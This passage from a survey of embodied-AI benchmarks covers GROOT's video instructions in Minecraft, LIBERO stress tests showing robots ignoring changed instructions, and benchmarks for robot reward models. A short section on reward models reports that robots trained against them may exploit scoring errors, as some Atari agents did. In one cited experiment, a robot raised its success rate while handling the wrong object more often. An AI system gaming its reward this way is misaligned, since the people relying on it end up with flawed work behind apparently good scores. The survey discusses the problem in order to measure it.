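A small change would turn "mine stone" into a test of this. An experimenter could place the agent between a cliff and an occupied stone house, with the house slightly closer, and record which one it mines. In a second version, the house could be a ruin, and the experimenter could tell the agent beforehand that the owner wants it cleared. An agent that mines the cliff in the first version and the ruin in the second has used information beyond the two-word instruction.

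### GROOT: a video as the instruction

In *GROOT*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) specified the task with a short gameplay video instead of a sentence. They argue that a video can show both a result and how to achieve it, whereas an image of a finished house doesn't show how to build it.

GROOT has two parts. An encoder turns the video into a goal representation, which is a set of lists of numbers. A policy then chooses actions based on this representation and what the agent sees. The two learn together from recordings of people playing, without any text. The encoder watches a whole clip, and the policy has to predict the player's actions in the same clip. Training minimises

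λ₁ × Σ −log π(a_t | s₁…s_t, g) + λ₂ × Σ D(q(g | whole clip) ‖ p(g | clip so far))

The first term is behavioural cloning, where π is the policy, a_t the player's action, s₁…s_t the images so far and g the goal representation. In the second term, q is the encoder's estimate of the goal from the whole clip, and p is a prediction of the goal from the clip so far. D measures how much information q adds to p. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance the two terms.

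As a simplified example, suppose a player with an axe stands in front of a tree and is equally likely to chop it down or walk past. If the clip shows the player chopping, recording "chop" in the goal takes log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. Also recording which of eight equally likely paths the player took to the trunk would bring the total to 4 bits. The second term penalizes these bits, so it discourages the encoder from storing details of movement, which would be useless in front of a different tree. GROOT collected about 1.5 times as much wood and twice as much seagrass with this penalty as without it.

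Cai and colleagues tested GROOT on Minecraft SkillForge, a set of 30 tasks. The instruction videos came from a different kind of landscape, so the agent couldn't simply repeat the movements. Ten players compared videos of the agents 1,500 times, using criteria written for each task. In the resulting Elo ratings, GROOT was far below experienced human players but 150 points above STEVE-1, which means it would win about 70 per cent of comparisons with STEVE-1.

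GROOT did especially well on tasks where the order of steps mattered. It built a snow golem in 60 per cent of attempts. It found diamonds in 4 of 25 attempts when given one video of digging down and another of tunnelling sideways, while STEVE-1 never found any. As with written instructions, a poor rating could mean either that the agent misread the video or that it lacked the skill to do the task.

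### When a video fits several tasks

In one experiment, Cai and colleagues joined a video of chopping trees to one of hunting animals. Given the combined video, GROOT chopped trees when it started in a forest and hunted when it started among animals, at about 60 per cent of the rate it reached with a single video. A person who provides such a video might want both tasks done, either one, or the wood first. GROOT doesn't have to work out which, because its surroundings determine which task it does.

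They also found that GROOT's behaviour depended heavily on which video they chose, and suspected that its goals did not match what people see in a video. They proposed training on human preferences as one remedy.

Their next agent, *GROOT-2* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), used captions instead. The paper describes two ways the encoder can fail. In mechanical imitation, the representation contains the demonstrator's movements, so an agent shown a video of someone walking forward and mining a diamond walks forward even if that takes it into lava. In posterior collapse, the representation contains nothing useful and the policy ignores the video. Many solutions between these extremes fit the recordings about equally well, so more recordings without captions won't necessarily produce the one people have in mind.

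GROOT-2 therefore also learns from labelled recordings, which made up about 35 per cent of its Minecraft data. Training pushes the representation of a video towards that of its label, so the encoder learns which features of a video people think are worth mentioning. The table shows success rates on 100 Minecraft tasks, with 30 attempts at each.

| Tasks | VPT, no instruction | STEVE-1, sentence | GROOT, video | GROOT-2, video | GROOT-2, sentence |
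|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat | 11% | 12% | 18% | 37% | 40% |
| Hunting | 20% | 9% | 28% | 48% | 43% |
| Riding | 7% | 54% | 26% | 51% | 46% |
| Breeding | 2% | 4% | 12% | 20% | 22% |
| Crafting | 4% | 5% | 15% | 27% | 18% |
| Mining | 7% | 6% | 22% | 36% | 37% |
| Interacting | 21% | 53% | 57% | 63% | 55% |
| Planting | 22% | 33% | 75% | 77% | 75% |

On hunting tasks, STEVE-1 did worse with an instruction than VPT did without one. GROOT-2 improved most over GROOT in riding, hunting and combat, where the agent has to find and follow a creature. In the hunting videos, GROOT kept repeating the attack action, while GROOT-2 tracked the animals.

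Tests with a simulated robot arm that pushes coloured blocks provided cleaner evidence. GROOT-2 succeeded in 76 per cent of attempts when its instruction was a video. When trained without labels, the model copied the arm's path, ignored the blocks' colours and shapes, and succeeded in only 10 per cent. The full model reached 82 per cent when its instruction was a sentence. Cai and colleagues suggest that videos led to less success than sentences because a video of one block being pushed to another also fits the task of pushing a block to a position relative to where it began.

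They chose these videos because the intention was fairly clear. A stricter test of task inference would use ambiguous videos and then change the scene so that each interpretation required a different push. The experimenter could also give the agent an unrelated video, or none. *MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses controls of this kind to test whether Minecraft agents benefit from earlier experience. It compares related experience with unrelated, reordered and no experience, and finds no reliable benefit. The same comparison with video instructions would show how much of the score depends on the video.

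*Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents* (Cai, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a more recent paper from the same group, tries to remove the ambiguity altogether. The researchers argue that language is too vague about exact positions, and that a close-up photograph can leave the target unclear when it includes other small objects. Their agent instead receives a picture of the scene from another viewpoint with the target object marked, plus an action such as "break" or "pick up". This makes success easy to check, so they could generate 100,000 training tasks, and practice on them made the agent about four times as successful. This is a good way to teach an agent to find things, but the person alone has to decide what the agent should do.

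### One wish in three forms

Suppose a player wants birch wood from the forest but wants the trees in her village left alone. The agent doesn't know whether she cares about the kind of tree, the place, both or neither. If these four possibilities are equally likely, its uncertainty is 2 bits.

| Form of the instruction | What it conveys | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence "chop down a tree" | The goal | Which trees are allowed |
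| A video of her felling a birch in the forest | One acceptable tree and a way to fell it | Whether the birch, the forest or her route mattered |
| Comparisons between clips of the agent | Her answer on each difference she is shown | Every difference she is not shown, and how much each one matters |

The sentence fits all four possibilities equally, so the 2 bits of uncertainty remain. She could add "only birch, and only from the forest", but people often leave out what seems obvious to them.

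The video is also consistent with all four combinations of preferences, but not equally. Suppose a quarter of the trees are birches that stand in the forest. Someone with neither preference would fell one of these birches a quarter of the time, someone with only one preference half the time, and someone with both every time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she has both preferences rises from 0.25 to 0.44, and about 1.8 bits of uncertainty remain. A learner that treats the video only as a path to follow would miss even this weak evidence about her preferences.

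Two comparisons can settle the matter if she answers reliably and can also say "no difference". One would compare a birch felled in the forest with an oak felled there, and the other would compare a birch felled in the forest with one felled in the village. But her answers wouldn't show how far she wants the agent to walk to spare a village tree.

Comparisons are a slow way to tell an agent which task to do. Picking out one of MCU's 3,452 tasks would take at least 12 comparisons, and an agent that has never cut down a tree has no clip of it to show the person comparing. That person would do better to describe the task in a sentence first, then use comparisons to settle what the sentence leaves unclear.

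## Robot suites with many household and tabletop tasks

Robotics researchers also have large collections of tasks, many of which come with recordings of people performing them. The most widely used for current robot models is LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) created it to study lifelong learning, in which a robot should learn a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. It has since become the standard test for vision-language-action models, which follow written instructions.

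Liu and colleagues wrote the tasks by taking sentence patterns from descriptions of everyday human activities and filling in objects from the simulator. Experts then steered the arm by hand through 50 demonstrations of each task, 6,500 in all. A program scores each attempt by checking a list of conditions. For "open the top drawer of the cabinet and put the bowl in it", the drawer must be open and the bowl inside it. The tasks form four suites.

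| Suite | Tasks | What differs between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 10 | Which of two identical bowls to put on a plate |
| Object | 10 | Which object to pick up and put in a basket |
| Goal | 10 | What to do with the same objects in the same places |
| LIBERO-100 | 100 | Objects, places and goals together, in 90 short tasks and 10 long ones |

In CALVIN (2022), a robot arm works at a table with a drawer, a sliding door, lights and blocks, and receives several instructions in a row. RoboCasa (2024) simulates everyday tasks in many kitchens. BEHAVIOR-1K (2023) contains 1,000 household activities, chosen using a survey of what people would want a robot to do.

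### Does the scene give the task away?

A LIBERO policy always receives a task instruction along with the camera images, but it doesn't always need the instruction. In the Object suite, each scene contains several groceries, and the demonstrations in that scene always pick up the same one, so a policy that has memorised the ten scenes can identify the task from the first image. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks start from the same scene, so the first image doesn't help identify the task. If the ten tasks are equally likely, this leaves log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of uncertainty, and a policy that ignored the instruction could succeed about one time in ten on average.

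If a scene always comes with the same instruction, a policy trained by behavioural cloning need not learn to use the instruction, because it can predict the demonstrator's actions from the images alone.

Even where the instruction matters, a policy may use it only as a label. Liu and colleagues tested this on the ten long tasks by replacing each instruction with a string such as "Task 5". The success rate, averaged over the course of training, was 50 per cent with these labels and between 46 and 52 per cent with the real instructions, depending on the language model that encoded them. None of the differences was statistically significant. A high score on the Goal suite therefore shows that a policy can distinguish ten familiar instructions, but not that it would understand a new one.

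### Soup instead of butter

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested what a robot does when it gets a new instruction in a scene from its demonstrations. In one scene of the Object suite, every demonstration shows the robot putting a can of alphabet soup in the basket. They kept the scene the same, told the robot to pick up the butter, and changed the success conditions to match, but the robot still put the soup in the basket.

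When the target was changed, success dropped almost to zero across the suite, and in nearly all the attempts that Fei and colleagues examined, the robot went for its old target. Poor motor control is therefore not the main explanation, because a robot that interpreted the request correctly but could not grasp the butter would still have reached for it.

The ordinary LIBERO test cannot detect this fault. Consider two policies that are equally skilful:

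| Policy | Told to fetch the soup, as in training | Told to fetch the butter |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch whatever the instruction names | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Fetch the soup whenever this scene appears | Succeeds | Fails |

The ordinary test uses only the instruction from training, so both policies score perfectly however many episodes the experimenter runs. Both also fit the demonstrations perfectly. A person would assume that the instruction was there for a reason, but these recordings contain no evidence of that. As with MAGICAL's red block, choosing the right policy depends on the learner's prior beliefs. OpenVLA, one of the models in the study, was trained on more than 970,000 recordings of many robots and tasks before it was trained on LIBERO, and it still did not follow the new instruction.

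Fei and colleagues also tested the models without instructions. OpenVLA-OFT, a faster and more accurate version of OpenVLA, did about as well on the Object suite as it had with them. When they instead replaced all the camera images with black frames, its success rate fell to nearly zero, which shows that the policy was relying on the images and hardly at all on the words.

In the blank-instruction test, Fei and colleagues report a significant drop only on the long tasks. This is puzzling because a policy with no instruction should also fail most of the Goal suite, where the instruction specifies which of the ten tasks to do. Either the drop on that suite was larger than their summary suggests, or something else in the test revealed the task.

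### How far the scores fell

The butter experiment was part of a larger set of stress tests. Two groups published altered versions of LIBERO in October 2025, and both argued that scores above 90 per cent were a misleading measure of what the models could do.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that LIBERO's test tasks differ from its training tasks only in the objects' starting positions, and only very slightly. They made larger changes to the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings. They then ran OpenVLA and two Physical Intelligence models, π0 and π0.5, 50 times on each task.

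The fall to 0.0 per cent that Zhou and colleagues highlight came mainly from changes to the objects' positions and to the task. When the objects in the Goal suite were moved, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, while π0.5 still succeeded 38 per cent of the time. Changes in appearance and wording often did less damage, but the researchers attribute much of this stability to memorised movements. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing that the robot was supposed to pick up, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot still fetched the salad dressing.

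LIBERO-Plus covers more models and also changes the camera's position, the robot's starting pose, the lighting and the image quality. The table shows success rates for five models that scored above 90 per cent on the original tasks.

| Model | Original | Camera moved | New starting pose | Instruction reworded | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 77.1% |
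| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 73.2% | 72.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 70.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 34.3% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 58.3% | 36.7% | 80.1% | 76.5% |

Moving the camera lowered the scores of the ten models in the study by an average of 62 percentage points, partly because their training had shown the table from only one angle. OpenVLA-OFT did better with its wrist camera, because the experiment moved only the camera that views the whole scene. These losses are serious for anyone who wants to use such a robot, but they are little evidence of whether it can identify the requested task, because a robot that correctly interprets "fetch the butter" will still miss if its estimate of the butter's position is wrong.

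Rewording the instruction cost only 25 points on average. This looks like good language understanding until the results are broken down by suite. (Fei and colleagues removed the easiest variations before calculating these scores, so they differ slightly from those above.)

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80.5% | 99.0% | 53.2% | 87.0% |
| π0 | 58.8% | 70.0% | 39.3% | 68.4% |
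| UniVLA | 83.9% | 86.9% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
| RIPT-VLA | 99.7% | 80.8% | 45.4% | 88.3% |

Seven of the ten models did worst on the Goal suite, the only suite in which a policy has to use the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT scored 99 per cent on the Object suite with reworded instructions, but it did about as well there with no instructions at all, so the score is no evidence that it understood the new wording. Zhou and colleagues describe the models both as severely sensitive to paraphrase and as apparently stable when instructions change. This inconsistency may arise because a model can be either, depending on whether the scene already shows which task to do.

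### Better scores in 2026

Some of these weaknesses can be fixed. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 additional recordings with varied camera angles, lighting, backgrounds and instructions. Its score with a moved camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent, although the training angles differed from the test angles by only 5 degrees. Its score with reworded instructions on the Goal suite rose much less, from 47.6 to 55.1 per cent.

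*ΔWAM* (2026) reports a success rate of 87.8 per cent over all the changes in LIBERO-Plus, compared with 85.7 per cent for π0.5. Its model succeeds in 91.2 per cent of attempts with reworded instructions and 96.2 per cent from a new starting pose, where the best model in the table above succeeded in about half. Changed viewpoints and large rearrangements of the objects remain difficult.

This is progress in robustness, but it doesn't address the problem shown in the butter experiment. None of the seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus alters what the robot is supposed to do, so a policy that ignores its instructions can still do well wherever the scene identifies the task. LIBERO-PRO includes changed tasks. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes how researchers now run it, with 200 attempts for each combination of suite and change. They report separate scores for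 changes to objects, positions, wording and task, along with the average of the four. On the Object suite, a policy that never read its instructions but was otherwise perfect could average 75 per cent while scoring zero on changed tasks. Readers who want evidence that a model follows instructions should therefore look at the changed-task score.

### Scoring a robot from video

A simulator tracks object positions, so a program can check whether the butter has reached the basket. These positions are not readily available in a real kitchen, so researchers train visual reward models, which take a video of a robot and a description of its task and score how well the robot did it. MineCLIP played a similar role in Minecraft. A reward model can score a video without regard to the task description, for instance by giving high scores to any movement that looks competent.

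*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that can detect this. It contains 2,831 recordings of 14 types of real robot, each with a human-checked score from 1 (no progress) to 5 (success). Most existing recordings show successes, so the researchers created failures from them by cutting some videos short before the robot finished and pairing others with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting an apple in a bowl becomes a failure if the instruction is changed to putting it on a plate. Since the video stays the same, only a model that takes the instruction into account can score both versions correctly.

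The main measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's score and the correct one. If the correct scores for three videos are 5, 1 and 3 and the model gives 4, 1 and 5, the errors are 1, 0 and 2, and their average is 1. In an experiment with three simulated tasks, robots tended to perform better when trained with reward models that had smaller errors, with a correlation of 0.83.

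None of the 22 models compared did well on every kind of task. The researchers' two models came first and fourth, ahead of much larger general-purpose models. The researchers' models had an advantage because they had trained on failures made by the same two methods as the failures in the test. But one of them was also useful on a real robot, which learned more from its scores than from those of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model, though less than from human scores.

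### Mistakes and recoveries

To show when a robot went wrong, a reward model has to estimate progress throughout the video, rather than give a single score at the end, and lower its estimate when the robot drops something. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReSTEP, a dataset for testing this. It contains 3,156 recordings, nearly 16 hours in all, of a robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. People marked the stages of each task and the moments when something went wrong, such as a dropped object or a missed grasp. Every recording ends in success, but 263 include a mistake.

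The correct progress value rises steadily through each stage, falls during a mistake and then rises again. The fall per video frame is

β = min(α, v / L)

where α is how fast progress was rising before the mistake, v is the progress at that point and L is the length of the mistake in frames. Suppose progress has reached 0.40 and was rising by 0.002 per frame when the robot drops a bottle, and the mistake lasts 50 frames. Then v / L is 0.008, so β is 0.002 and progress falls to 0.30. If the stage should end at 0.50 and 80 frames remain, progress then rises by 0.0025 per frame. This is a convention rather than a measurement, since a bottle that rolls under the table sets the robot back further than one that lands beside its hand.

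Wang, Niu and colleagues compared their model, REMORA, with an earlier model, SARM. REMORA keeps a memory of earlier images and considers several possible values for the current progress. If the image fits both 0.3 and 0.7, for instance, REMORA chooses the value closer to its previous estimate instead of their average, which would be wrong in either case. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the whole task, and the rank correlation, which is 1 when a model orders all the moments of a recording correctly by progress.

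| Task | Test recordings with a mistake | Error, REMORA | Error, SARM | Correlation, REMORA | Correlation, SARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 1 of 196 | 1.1% | 1.8% | 0.999 | 0.988 |
| Bottles | 25 of 120 | 3.3% | 3.5% | 0.959 | 0.978 |

REMORA has the smaller error on both tasks, but most of the test recordings contain no mistakes. On the bottle task, where mistakes are more common, its lead in accuracy is small and SARM orders the moments better. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence about which model tracks mistakes better. Separate scores for the marked mistakes and the recoveries after them would show this more directly.

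### Progress or the passage of time

In a successful demonstration, progress and time go together. Many earlier tests asked only whether a model gave higher scores to later images, and a clock would pass such a test perfectly. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, designed a benchmark to separate the two. RRM-Bench-1K consists of 1,117 videos of five types of real robot, filmed by up to three cameras, and it tests reward models on four contrasts:

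- The robot makes the right movement, but the movement has no effect.
- The robot moves the object to the wrong place or breaks another condition of the task.
- The robot achieves what it should and then undoes it.
- The camera does not show the part of the scene that would settle whether the robot succeeded.

In the first three cases, a good model should score the video lower than a matching video with nothing wrong. In the last case, it should indicate that it cannot tell.

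Liang and colleagues tested 27 models. The best ranked whole attempts well enough to pick out the successful ones, but their moment-by-moment scores tracked how much of the attempt had elapsed more closely than the actual state of the task. No model indicated when the decisive view was missing. The RoboReward model was good at sorting finished attempts but the worst at detecting when a robot had undone its work. This may be partly because its training included successful videos that had been cut short, which show unfinished work but rarely show work being undone.

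How much these faults matter depends on what the scores are for. Picking the best of ten finished attempts only requires scores that rank them correctly. A robot that trains on the scores may exploit their errors, as some of the Atari agents did. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which training against a fixed reward model raised the success rate but also made the robot handle the wrong object more often. Better performance after training therefore doesn't prove that the reward is accurate, as *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) also warns. The constant reward that kept Hopper upright is an extreme example of an inaccurate reward that still produced good performance.

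Some newer reward models take into account the instruction as well as the movement. *Robometer* (2026) describes one trained partly on comparisons between recordings. In the paper's examples, the estimated progress stays low when a robot smoothly carries out the wrong task. However, the comparisons train the model to rate how well a robot does a stated task, not to infer which task the person has in mind.

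### Does any suite withhold the task?

In their standard form, none of these suites requires a robot to infer an unnamed task from demonstrations or preferences. LIBERO, its altered versions, CALVIN and RoboCasa supply an instruction, and BEHAVIOR-1K specifies the activity. The reward-model benchmarks also state the task the robot should have done. According to Liang and colleagues, some reward models can take a goal image or a recorded demonstration instead of a sentence. A model given a recording has to infer what matters in it, but these benchmarks don't test whether it can do so when the recording fits several tasks.

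LIBERO's Goal suite would be a good starting point for testing whether a robot can infer which task is intended, because it already has ten tasks in one scene, 50 demonstrations of each and a program to score them. An experimenter could remove the instruction and show the robot a single demonstration, or let it ask a simulated teacher to compare clips. From comparisons alone, the robot would need at least four to identify one of the ten tasks.

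With a fixed list of ten tasks, one clear demonstration would probably be enough to identify the task, as it nearly was in Watch-And-Help. A harder version would use new tasks and ambiguous demonstrations. For example, if a recording shows the robot putting the butter in the basket, the person may want the butter or whatever is nearest the basket. Testers could move the butter to the far side of the table, put the soup in its place, and see which goal the robot had inferred. A second demonstration in the new scene could then show whether the robot was right.
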